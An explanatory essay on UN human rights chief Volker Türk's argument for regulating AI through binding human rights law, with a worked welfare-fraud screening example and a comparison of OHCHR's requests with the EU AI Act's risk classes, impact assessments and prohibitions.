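# Volker Türk's case for regulating AI through human rights law

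## Türk's office and his argument for law over voluntary principles

Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer, has been the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's most senior human rights official, since October 2022. He runs an office, known as OHCHR, that publishes reports and helps governments meet their human rights obligations. Since 2023 he has argued that governments should regulate artificial intelligence through binding human rights law rather than leave it to principles that companies write for themselves. In September 2026 he warned that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity", as Katanich reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

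On 24 July 2026 the UN General Assembly gave Türk a second four-year term, which runs to October 2030. The vote was 144 to 10, with 13 abstentions, and the United States, Russia and Israel voted against. The UN's account of the debate, *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights* (2026), does not mention AI. The American delegate called the reappointment "classic UN cronyism", Russia wanted the term to end with the outgoing Secretary-General's, and Israel accused OHCHR of political motives. The American deputy ambassador also threatened to reassess US funding of the UN, according to AP's *UN human rights chief wins second term despite opposition from US* (2026).

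The threat matters because Türk has little else to work with. He can report, advise and criticise in public, but he cannot fine a company, withdraw a product or order a parliament to legislate, so he needs governments to act. In *A divided vote for the UN's human rights chief*, CIVICUS read the vote as a sign of how fragile such a system is when it "depends on states cooperating and providing funding".

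### The law he relies on

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is the usual starting point, but it is not a treaty. In 1966 states wrote its content into two treaties, known as covenants, that bind every country that joins them. One covers civil and political rights, including privacy, fair trials and peaceful assembly, and the other covers economic, social and cultural rights, including work, health and education. Kenya's national human rights commission (KNCHR) explains in *International Human Rights Law* that the system rests mainly on treaties and customary law (practice that states follow because they regard it as law). Declarations and guidelines help people interpret it.

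FIDH's *Obligations of states under the main UN Human Rights Instruments* describes three duties that a state takes on when it joins a human rights treaty. The state must respect rights by not interfering with them itself. It must protect people against violations by others, including private companies. It must also fulfil rights by making it possible for everyone to exercise them. A police force that scans every face in a public square may breach the duty to respect rights. If a private employer's hiring software turns women away, the state may have failed in its duty to protect them.

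Most rights can be limited if the limits are necessary and proportionate, but some prohibitions, such as those on torture and slavery, leave governments no discretion. Chatham House, the London policy institute, illustrates the test for limits with the right of peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the civil and political covenant, first asks whether the state interfered with the right. If so, it asks whether the interference had a basis in law, and whether it was necessary for a listed aim, such as public safety, and proportionate to that aim. Police who wanted cameras to identify everyone at a demonstration would need a legal basis and a real safety aim, and would have to explain why searching for a few named suspects would not be enough. Chatham House concludes that human rights law does not forbid facial recognition where there are good security reasons and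 proper constraints.

These treaties are addressed to states. For companies, the main text is the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council, the UN's intergovernmental human rights body, endorsed in June 2011. The 31 principles cover the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and the victim's access to remedy. They deliberately use "must" for the state's duty and "should" for the company's responsibility. The document creates no new obligations in international law, and its commentary leaves companies' legal liability largely to national law.

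The Guiding Principles also distinguish human rights due diligence from human rights impact assessment, two terms that are often confused. Due diligence is a continuing process in which a company assesses its effects on people's rights, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action worked and reports on it to outsiders. An impact assessment is the study at the start of that process, in which the company works out who could be affected, which rights are at stake and how its plans could harm those people. A company that completes an assessment but doesn't act on it has not carried out due diligence. Both are concerned with risks to people, so ordinary corporate risk management, which looks at lawsuits and lost sales, is not enough.

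### What Türk inherited, and what he added in July 2023

In September 2021, Türk's predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that put human rights at high risk. The moratorium would last until adequate safeguards existed, and she wanted governments to ban any application that could not comply with human rights law. EPIC's *UN Calls for Moratorium on Harmful AI* (2021) quotes the recommendation. According to Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*, the accompanying OHCHR report found that states and businesses had often rushed AI into use and were largely failing to do proper due diligence. The report also called for due diligence throughout a system's lifecycle.

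Türk inherited all of this. He made his own contribution on 12 July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, in a speech at a side event of the Human Rights Council's 53rd session. In *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights* (2023), he described two schools of thought about AI regulation. One focuses on risk. It sets few detailed rules, relies mainly on developers to regulate and assess themselves, and asks companies to identify and reduce risks. Türk thinks this puts too much responsibility on the private sector and leaves large gaps. The other school, which he favours, builds human rights into every stage, from collecting and selecting data to designing, developing, deploying and using the product.

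He then set out what regulation should contain:

1. It should start from the people whom AI harms or is likely to harm. Lawmakers should listen to them and to those who have spent years documenting the damage, with particular attention to women and minorities. The areas that need most care are justice, policing, migration, social protection and financial services.
2. It should require assessments of human rights risks before, during and after use, along with transparency, independent oversight and effective remedies. Governments should ban or suspend systems that cannot comply with human rights law until protections exist.
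3. Governments should enforce the laws they already have, including data protection law, competition law and the rules for particular sectors such as health and finance.
4. Governments should not accept the industry's assurance that self-regulation is enough, or let it define the legal framework. Türk pointed to social media as the place where the world should have learned this.

He added that companies remain responsible under the Guiding Principles for what they bring to market. He also suggested an international advisory body for especially risky technologies, which would publish its deliberations and recommend how to align national rules with human rights. He called this idea worth exploring but not an immediate solution. Campaigners went further. AUDRi's *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), whose signatories include Amnesty International, presents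 the speech as a call for a global agreement convened by the UN.

The two schools overlap. Türk accepts risk assessment, and said in February 2026 that AI "needs to be developed on the basis of risk assessments", in the New Delhi interview that Sharma published as *UN rights chief* (2026). Bachelet's approach also set stricter legal requirements for more dangerous uses. Türk objects to developers choosing which risks to assess, setting the tolerable level and then judging the results themselves. Binding laws that sort AI systems by risk don't fit neatly into either school. Chatham House credited the European Union with putting human rights at the core of its draft AI Act, while digital rights groups told Computer Weekly that the original 2021 proposal put technical standards and risk mitigation ahead of rights.

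Türk has repeated the main points since, with different comparisons. At Stanford University on 14 February 2024, he said that companies and countries "have largely failed" to uphold human rights in developing AI, The Stanford Daily reported in *U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights cautions against AI* (2024). In New Delhi two years later, he compared AI with medicines, which manufacturers test at length before sale, and said companies should carry out an impact assessment when they design, roll out and market an AI tool. By then he was also talking more about power, noting that some technology companies have bigger budgets than some smaller countries.

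### How the argument works

Türk states his conclusion more often than he explains his reasoning, but readers can still work out the steps. Chatham House explains several of them in more detail than he does.

Türk's argument starts from the fact that governments have already agreed to a set of values, so they do not need to agree on new ones for AI. In remarks that appear in Stanford HAI's *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights* (2024), he called human rights "the one cross-cutting set of laws we have in place" for dealing with AI. Every state is party to at least some of the core treaties, and Chatham House doubts that today's divided governments could negotiate a replacement. This is a good argument, but governments' consent is incomplete. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, which has never ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, or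 China, which has never ratified the one on civil and political rights.

The duties also specify who owes what to whom. A right against discrimination has a holder and a state that must answer for it, whereas a corporate code that promises "fairness" doesn't specify who is entitled to it or what counts as breaking the promise. Chatham House found that many sets of AI principles never mention human rights, and that of those that do, only about 15 per cent use them as a framework. This leaves companies and the public with many documents that differ in substance and vocabulary.

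Under human rights law, someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty government algorithm may be able to go to court. When a business commits the abuse, the Guiding Principles restate the state's duty to provide access to an effective remedy. Courts do not award remedies for breaches of ethics as such, and a company can rewrite its own code of ethics if it dislikes it. LSE's *International Human Rights Law* explains that a complainant must normally exhaust domestic remedies before going to an international body, so the claim depends on the quality of the national courts that hear it.

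The argument that states must pass new AI laws rests on their duty to protect people from abuse by companies. A government can breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps against such abuse, and legislation is one of those steps. On this reading, states already have an obligation to regulate AI.

But the Guiding Principles let governments choose the means, and recommend a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. So Türk's case for law also depends on showing that voluntary measures have not worked or will not work. His evidence for this is mostly by analogy. In New Delhi he cited Myanmar, where hate speech against the Rohingya minority spread on social media platforms. That is a serious example of the harm that can result when a technology industry polices itself, but it concerns a different product. The 2021 finding about missing due diligence is more relevant,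 and it is a criticism of governments as well as companies.

### Too general for engineers?

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes a right to privacy but does not specify an acceptable error rate for engineers. *Clarifying human rights standards through artificial intelligence initiatives* examines the causes of legal uncertainty in this area and the need to fill the gaps.

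Chatham House replies that human rights law provides a method for weighing competing interests and decades of rulings that apply it. A British case illustrates how a general rule can lead to a technical requirement. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not met its legal duty to consider whether its practices could discriminate. The manufacturer had refused, citing commercial confidentiality, to release details that would have allowed testing. The judges accepted that the refusal might be understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty. Public bodies buying such systems now have a strong reason to insist on testing them for bias.

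The reply is convincing for a known system in a known setting but weaker for a general-purpose model. The Guiding Principles describe an impact assessment as a study of specific impacts on specific people in a specific context, and a developer training such a model has only a rough idea of the contexts. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke on the panel after Türk's 2024 address, said that AI's applications are far harder to foresee than those of other technologies. Chatham House concedes that human rights law develops slowly and is "not sufficient" as a complete system for managing AI. It recommends human rights as a baseline, to which governments and companies can add other rules.

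### Binding on companies only through national law?

On his 2024 visit to California, Türk met OpenAI, Meta and Google. "You have already existing obligations and you need to apply them," he said of technology companies in an interview for Axios' *UN official says tech needs to do no harm* (2024). Axios noted that the Guiding Principles he was invoking are not binding, and that a long effort to turn them into a treaty had not succeeded. "Obligations" is therefore too strong a word for the Guiding Principles alone, which are closer to the voluntary codes Türk criticises than his language suggests. Google's head of human rights, Alex Walden, said at Stanford that many companies, including Google, apply them. Companies do so by choice, except where national law requires it.

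Türk has conceded part of this. At a Geneva summit for the Universal Declaration's 75th anniversary, he said that such frameworks might not be enough and that legal and multilateral ones were also needed, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance*. The better answer is that the system is supposed to reach companies through national law. OHCHR's June 2026 report takes this view, saying that states must regulate private actors across the AI value chain, according to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

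That answer works within a country's borders but not as well across them, because international human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, as the commentary to the Guiding Principles acknowledges. Türk himself complains that a handful of companies in North America hold the power over AI. If one of their products harms someone in Nairobi, Kenya has a duty to protect that person but may have little control over the company, while the United States can regulate the company but generally has no duty to protect someone in Kenya from it.

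Governments have also shown little interest in closing the gap. At the New Delhi summit where Türk compared AI with medicines, representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a joint declaration on AI. Its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

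## How human rights impact assessments would work across an AI system's life

### Which systems need one

Any law that requires human rights impact assessments has to specify which AI systems need them. The European Union faced this question while negotiating the AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk classes and puts the heaviest duties on those who make or use "high-risk" systems. On 8 November 2023, Türk sent the negotiators a letter, *Open letter to European Union highlights issues with AI Act* (2023), and attached an analysis by OHCHR.

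OHCHR argued that a system's risk class should depend on the harm to human rights it causes or could foreseeably cause, and that classification should "not be exclusively technical or safety-oriented". For example, software that ranks job applicants can't physically injure anyone and may run for years without a fault, so a safety engineer would find little wrong with it. If it ranks women below equally qualified men, OHCHR would still want it classified as high-risk.

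OHCHR also objected to a proposal that would let companies avoid the stricter rules by deciding for themselves that their products were not high-risk. It expected the proposal to create legal uncertainty and weaken enforcement. A company has an interest in deciding that its product is not high-risk, and unless it has to report that decision, outsiders may never learn about it.

### A duty that states already have

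The letter dealt with one law. OHCHR set out a more general legal basis in a June 2026 report, A/HRC/62/33. It wrote the report under *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote.

OHCHR treats due diligence here as a government duty that is decades older than AI, although people usually discuss it as something companies do. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* explains that the report traces the duty to two classic disputes between states.

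The first is the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible because a state may not let anyone use its territory to cause serious injury of this kind in another state. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held Albania liable, without finding that it had laid the mines, because they could not have been laid without its knowledge and it had warned nobody.

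So a state can be responsible for harm it did not itself inflict. But both cases concerned injury to another state, not to a government's own residents. The Trail Smelter tribunal also required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, which fits badly with the precautionary principle OHCHR relies on elsewhere in the report.

A more useful precedent is the climate opinion that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) issued on 29 May 2025 at the request of Chile and Colombia. Verfassungsblog's *Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025) describes the standard the court developed, which García Salamanca says requires forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedy. OHCHR applies all these requirements to AI. Türk welcomed the opinion when it came out, calling it a landmark for the region "and beyond", according to ReliefWeb's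 *Türk hails stance by Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2025).

However, the opinion is advisory and comes from a regional court. The science is also much more settled on greenhouse gases than on the effects of a hiring algorithm. But the underlying principle applies more widely. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* notes that the International Court of Justice, in its own climate opinion of July 2025, confirmed that due diligence under customary law concerns conduct and not just results. On that reasoning, a government that buys an untested system could be at fault for failing to check it.

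The duty begins when a state knows, or ought to know, that harm is foreseeable. Researchers have already documented algorithmic bias and automated errors, so OHCHR thinks governments can no longer claim they didn't know. García Salamanca concludes that this effectively requires states to prove that a system is safe, instead of requiring victims to prove harm. The knowledge standard alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because a government that knows many systems discriminate does not yet know whether a particular one does. It does know enough to be obliged to investigate.

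OHCHR names four features of AI that make finding out harder:

- **Opacity.** Outsiders often can't explain a system's output, and the problem grows when several AI agents interact.
- **Scale.** A small error rate can quickly affect a whole population.
- **Dependence on data.** Systems use large amounts of personal information and sometimes rely on correlations with no causal basis.
- **Fragmented supply chains.** Chip makers, cloud providers, data brokers, labelling contractors and users may all be in different countries, so no single government oversees the whole. Exploitative work in data labelling can escape regulation this way.

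In OHCHR's view these features raise the standard of care that states owe.

### An invented example: screening for welfare fraud

In an invented example, a welfare agency wants to use software to screen 1,000,000 claimants for fraud. One per cent of them, or 10,000 people, are committing fraud. The software catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000.

- Correct flags: 90% of 10,000 = 9,000
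- Wrong flags: 5% of 990,000 = 49,500
- Total flags: 58,500, of which 49,500, or about 85%, are of innocent people

The vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, because the software classifies 949,500 of the million people correctly. Software that flagged nobody would score 99%. The wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because there are 99 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, and even a low error rate among so many people produces a lot of wrong flags.

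A human rights impact assessment would examine who the 49,500 wrongly flagged people are. Suppose that 200,000 of the claimants belong to an ethnic minority and that fraud is equally common in every group, but the software wrongly flags 13% of innocent people in the minority and 3% of other innocent claimants. It still wrongly flags 49,500 people in total and is still 95% accurate. But 25,740 of those people, more than half, belong to the minority, which makes up a fifth of all claimants.

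The assessment would also cover whether the agency could protect public money with less harm, which is the test of necessity and proportionality. A stricter setting might catch only 60% of the fraud but flag only 0.5% of innocent people. The agency would miss another 3,000 cases of fraud and spare 44,550 innocent claimants. Which setting is better depends largely on what happens to people who are flagged. The looser setting may be defensible if they get a letter asking for a payslip, but the agency would struggle to justify it if they lose their rent money for two months.

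### From data to monitoring

According to CADE, OHCHR recommends impact assessments throughout the AI lifecycle, along with independent audits and monitoring in real use. OHCHR wants affected communities, civil society and technical experts to take part. These recommendations are general, so the details below illustrate how the welfare agency and its supplier might apply them.

The developer would begin by recording where the data came from, who is missing from them, and how officials made the earlier decisions that the software will learn from. If fraud investigators concentrated on certain districts, people there will appear in the fraud records more often, whether or not they cheat more. Caseworkers and claimants' groups can point out such problems and explain why a seasonal worker's income varies. The developer would give buyers a written account of the data's origins and gaps, and would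 decide whether to use, correct or discard the data.

During design, the developer would measure error rates for each group and compare the software with simpler methods, such as random checks. Independent specialists should be able to repeat the tests. Claimants' representatives should have a say in which errors are tolerable, since claimants will suffer the consequences. The developer would publish the test results, including the failures, and then continue, redesign the product or abandon it.

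The agency takes over the assessment when it decides to buy a system. According to García Salamanca, many jurisdictions have a general requirement for public authorities to carry out impact assessments, but no binding standards for buying privately developed AI. Centro Diritti Umani's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* reports that OHCHR wants governments to close this gap with independent assessments, continued monitoring and contract terms that hold suppliers to account. This may be the most useful stage for an assessment, because the agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. It can insist on access for auditors, a right to test the software on its own claimants and a right to cancel. It would publish its assessment and the main contract terms, and could still back out of the purchase.

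Before switching the system on, the agency would assess its own use of it, including what a flag triggers, who reviews it and how much time the reviewer has. At two hours a case, reviewing 58,500 flags would take 117,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 70 full-time caseworkers. Ten reviewers could not provide meaningful human oversight of that many flags. The agency would also discuss its plans with claimants and publish the assessment before launch. OHCHR says the precautionary principle may require the agency not to use the system at all if it can't adequately assess or reduce the risks in a sensitive area such as welfare.

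Once the system is running, an independent body would track complaints, overturned decisions and error rates by group. It would also look for cumulative harm, such as when the welfare, tax and housing authorities all flag a family because of the same faulty record. Regular public reports would let outsiders check whether the agency had corrected earlier problems. The agency, or a regulator with power over it, would then keep, change, suspend or withdraw the system.

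### The comparison with medicines

At a Geneva summit on 7 July 2026, Türk repeated the comparison with medicines he had made in New Delhi. He said a new medicine goes through years of clinical trials, regulatory review and market approval, and asked why AI does not get the same care. He also said powerful interests had delayed action on climate change by casting doubt on the science, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Komiseri Türk, yapay zekanın insanlara hizmet etmesini sağlamayı görev edindiklerini söyledi*.

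The comparison with drug regulation works for timing, because the manufacturer has to look for harm before releasing a product instead of leaving the public to prove it afterwards. But a drug company can't approve its own drug, and in his interview with Sharma, Türk did not mention a regulator that could refuse permission. OHCHR's proposal comes closer to drug regulation, with supervisory authorities that can investigate companies and order independent audits in higher-risk cases.

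Software also changes more than a medicine does. A pill has the same ingredients in every pharmacy, but the welfare agency could double the number of people it wrongly accuses by changing one setting. A single approval before sale would not catch that, so monitoring after launch matters more than the drug comparison suggests.

### What the EU adopted

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, governs "fundamental rights impact assessments"; "fundamental rights" is the EU's term for human rights. The EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* lists no change to Article 27 among the main amendments.

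| What OHCHR asked for in 2023 | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| Classification by foreseeable harm to human rights | A list of high-risk uses, including employment, education, policing and public benefits. Harm to fundamental rights counts, as well as harm to health and safety. |
| No self-exemption by companies | A provider may exempt a system on the list if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify. |
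| Assessments by public and private users | Only public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems must carry them out. |
| Coverage of the whole lifecycle | The user assesses the system before first use and updates the assessment when relevant facts change. |
| Transparency about the results | The user notifies a supervisory authority. Public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public. |
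| Participation of affected people | The preamble encourages it, but Article 27 does not require it. |
| Involvement of independent public authorities | The authority receives the results but does not have to approve them. |

OHCHR therefore got a narrower form of the assessments it wanted, and it failed to keep self-exemption out of the Act. The welfare agency would probably have to carry out an assessment, and its supplier could not use the exemption, because the software profiles individuals. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, despite OHCHR's opposition.

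The 2024 text of the European Union's *Article 49 Registration* still requires companies that exempt themselves to register the system in a public EU database, and Article 80 lets authorities re-examine a classification they have reason to doubt. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. The Parliament and the Council refused and settled on a simpler procedure, Cooley reports. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on what counts as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

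None of the high-risk rules apply yet. The 2026 amendment moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. For systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before the high-risk rules began, the 2024 Act had already set a deadline of 2 August 2030, though Cooley describes it as new. A welfare agency that installs its fraud screen in early 2027 and doesn't substantially change it could run it for three years before the Act required an assessment.

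One reason for the delay is that technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the high-risk standards by October 2026. In 2023, OHCHR warned that these bodies would have far-reaching effects on human rights, and asked for open access to their work and money for under-resourced civil society groups to take part.

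Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and makes excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were largely cosmetic and only bought time. The cost of compliance is a fair concern for a small company whose software does little harm. It is a weaker objection in the welfare case, where 49,500 claimants would otherwise bear the consequences of the agency's errors.

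### Where assessments break down

Much of the evidence on human rights impact assessments in practice concerns how rarely governments carry them out. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, reported in 2025 that states were largely buying and deploying AI without them, as quoted by Sanchez-Graells in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*. OHCHR said in its 2023 analysis that its work with leading AI developers had shown such assessments to be feasible for companies. Researchers would still have to compare similar systems with and without an assessment to show that assessments prevent harm.

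An organisation can also complete an assessment without learning anything from it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, if possible with an automated tool, to simplify compliance. The welfare agency could truthfully write that a caseworker reviews every flag, even if caseworkers have only two minutes for each one. Evidence that the process has led an agency to change or reject a system is a better sign that it is serious than a completed questionnaire.

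Trade secrecy can prevent an assessment from starting, and it hindered testing in the South Wales Police case. OHCHR wants governments to remove excessive trade-secret claims that block access to justice. Under its precautionary principle, an agency also should not use a sensitive system it can't assess. If enough public buyers were willing to refuse such systems, suppliers would have to disclose enough for an assessment or lose the sale.

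Developers of general-purpose models can't foresee every use, and a user such as the welfare agency knows how it will use the model but can't examine it. The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models and assigns the rights assessment to certain users of high-risk systems. Those users depend on the developer for information, and a small public agency may not have the bargaining power to get it.

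Jurisdiction is a smaller obstacle for the EU than for most governments. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's rule covering providers who sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. A country with a small market could adopt the same rule, but a foreign company might stop selling there.

The most serious gap concerns states that lack the skill or the will to comply. García Salamanca points out that the report proposes no binding way to enforce the duty, and closes by recommending that states use OHCHR's advisory services. Advice can help a government that wants to test its fraud software and doesn't know how, but it does little when a government doesn't want to find out how many innocent people the software flags. That government would decide whether to assess the system, pay for the assessment and judge the results, an arrangement Türk rejects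 when companies propose it for themselves.

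## Bans, transparency and redress

When an assessment identifies a risk that neither the developer nor the buyer can reduce enough, the state can ban the system, suspend it, or decide not to use it. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), which accompanied Bachelet's call for a moratorium, recommends each of these responses for different situations.

A ban is appropriate when an AI use cannot comply with human rights law, however well the technology works. OHCHR's examples were government social scoring and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds. Better data would not make these systems compliant, because their purpose violates human rights.

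OHCHR recommended a moratorium on remote biometric recognition (identifying people at a distance by their face, voice or walk) in public spaces. It would last at least until the authorities could show that they met privacy and data protection standards and that the technology had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects.

A government can also decide not to deploy a system. OHCHR said states should not use AI to deliver public services if they can't effectively reduce the risks. Such a decision takes no new legislation, but it doesn't stop the supplier from selling the software to a private company or a later minister from buying it.

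### Precaution in policing, borders, welfare and war

In its June 2026 report, OHCHR uses the precautionary principle to argue against deploying some AI systems. Under this principle, serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved it, whereas governments usually restrict a product once they have evidence that it causes harm. OHCHR combines the principle with the state's duty to prevent foreseeable harm. A government that can't adequately assess or reduce a grave risk can't show that it is meeting that duty, so it may have to refrain from deploying the system.

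According to Centro Diritti Umani, OHCHR wants states to refrain from deploying AI, or prohibit its deployment, in law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military applications if they can't effectively reduce the risks. This still allows some AI in those areas. For example, a welfare agency could probably assess and then use a tool that translates its forms.

People can't avoid the state in policing, immigration, military action or welfare, and its mistakes are often hard to undo. A wrong match can lead police to arrest an innocent person, and an army can't reverse a killing. In his July 2026 Geneva speech, published in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, Türk worried about automated decisions on "whether you return to a country where you could face torture". This argument is weakest for welfare, because an agency can repay money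 and could run a small trial in which payments continue until a caseworker has checked each flagged case.

García Salamanca notes that the principle lowers the amount of evidence needed to justify restraint. It does not determine how much uncertainty is too much. Restraint can also carry risks, since a border force that rejects a screening tool may miss a trafficker. A government that considered only the risks of using a technology would never use any, so it also has to weigh the risks of not using it.

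### The uses Türk and his Office want to stop

Most of the list comes from the annex to Türk's November 2023 letter to the EU's negotiators. The reasons come partly from that annex and partly from the 2021 report.

- Facial recognition of crowds threatens privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and freedom of movement. Police have to scan everyone's face to find a few people, and those who expect the police to identify them may stay away from a protest. OHCHR called the practice "indiscriminate" and welcomed the European Parliament's position, which was a complete ban on live use in public. In general, it wanted highly intrusive surveillance strictly limited or, where appropriate, prohibited.
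- Biometric sorting by skin colour, gender or other protected traits threatens equality as well as privacy. It singles people out on the grounds that non-discrimination law is meant to take off the table. OHCHR wanted a ban.
- Emotion inference threatens privacy, liberty and the right to a fair trial. Researchers have found only a weak link between emotions and facial expressions, which also vary between cultures. An interrogator could take a nervous suspect for a liar. OHCHR supported a ban here too.
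- Individual crime prediction threatens the right to a fair trial and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The software learns from police records, which partly reflect where officers have looked before. OHCHR said that an AI assessment alone should not count as reasonable suspicion, because it is only a probability. It backed a ban on such tools in 2023.
- Untargeted face scraping, the mass copying of photographs to build recognition databases, threatens privacy. The people in the pictures have not agreed to it, and most are not suspected of anything. OHCHR wanted a ban on this as well.
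- Weapons that kill without human involvement threaten the right to life. Türk joined calls for their "urgent prohibition" on 7 September 2026, in the speech where he also sought agreed red lines for AI, as Raja reported in *UN* (2026). He was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous drones, allegedly deployed by Russia, had killed three Ukrainians the month before. Ukraine has reportedly tested such weapons too, according to Global Issues' *AI*.

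The scope of a weapons ban would depend on what "human involvement" means. A soldier who takes two seconds to approve each target that software selects is involved in some sense. In July, Türk called for a higher standard of human oversight for AI in general, with an identified person who has the authority, competence, time, independence and power to change or stop the system. A treaty that adopted this standard would cover many more weapons than one that banned only fully autonomous drones.

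### What the AI Act prohibits

The prohibitions in the Commission's original proposal for the EU's AI Act covered manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and live biometric identification by police. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) records that the final Act contained more prohibitions, and that groups such as EDRi and Access Now played an important role in defending fundamental rights during the legislative process. Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025) lists eight prohibitions, which cover all five of the civilian uses above, mostly more narrowly than OHCHR wanted.

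| OHCHR's position in 2023 | Article 5 of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Strict limits or a ban on facial recognition of crowds | Bans live identification by police in public spaces. Exceptions cover searches for certain victims and missing people, specific imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. |
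| Ban on sorting by skin colour, gender or other protected traits | Bans systems that infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender, age and disability are not on the list. |
| Ban on emotion inference | Bans it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. |
| Ban on individual crime prediction | Bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. |
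| Ban on untargeted face scraping | Bans it for images from the internet or CCTV. |

Only the scraping ban closely matches OHCHR's request. The Act's ban on emotion inference does not cover police stops and interrogations, which particularly worried OHCHR. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* also exempts the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement from the ban on biometric sorting. The Act's high-risk rules will cover some of these gaps, but not before December 2027.

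The bans also leave a gap in Denmark and Ireland, which have opt-outs from EU policing law. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the bans on police use of remote identification, biometric sorting and individual risk assessment rest on the EU treaty's data protection article. The other bans rest on its internal market article. The police bans therefore do not fully apply in the two countries.

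The largest gap is in Article 2, which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exempts autonomous weapons and an intelligence agency's facial recognition, but the Act does cover police who use the same software for ordinary crime. Türk's Office had argued that intrusive powers call for more safeguards, and that existing systems in these fields disproportionately target marginalised people. Three weeks later, campaigners made a similar appeal in Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023). Governments using excluded systems do not face the Act's regulators or fines, but they remain bound by their human rights treaties.

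The EU has since added two bans that OHCHR did not request in 2023. They cover AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

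For general image generators, these bans work more like a suspension. Under the preamble to the European Union's amending law, a provider breaks the rule if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, so a company that adds adequate filters can stay on the market. The preamble also defends the bans as proportionate limits on free expression and business freedom, since a ban can itself interfere with rights.

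### The cost of a ban

The main objection to banning these tools is that police and security services would lose real benefits. Live facial recognition might find an abducted child in a railway station before the kidnapper boards a train. In July Türk gave his usual reply to complaints about regulation, saying that regulation and innovation are "not a trade-off" because safety standards are the reason people trust medicines, cars and aircraft. That is a good defence of standards, but it does little to answer the objection to bans, which prevent people from benefiting from a product at all.

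Necessity and proportionality provide a better answer. Under OHCHR's version of the test, a measure must first be capable of achieving its aim. Searching one station for the missing child for a few hours could pass if everyone else's data were deleted immediately. Permanent cameras that check every demonstrator for unpaid fines would fail, because the aim is minor and the authorities could send a letter instead.

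If faces are a poor guide to emotions, the police lose little by giving up emotion inference. Live facial recognition can work, so a total ban is harder to justify, and the AI Act's narrow exceptions are closer to what the proportionality test requires. Still, police who want to use it in rare emergencies need cameras, software and watch lists ready in advance, and they may be tempted to use them more widely. OHCHR asks states to take account of their existing surveillance before adding to it. A moratorium handles this problem better than a permanent ban or immediate use, because the police would first have to prove that their safeguards work.

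### One claimant's route to a remedy

Suppose one of the 49,500 people wrongly flagged in the invented welfare example is a seasonal worker, and the agency stops her payments.

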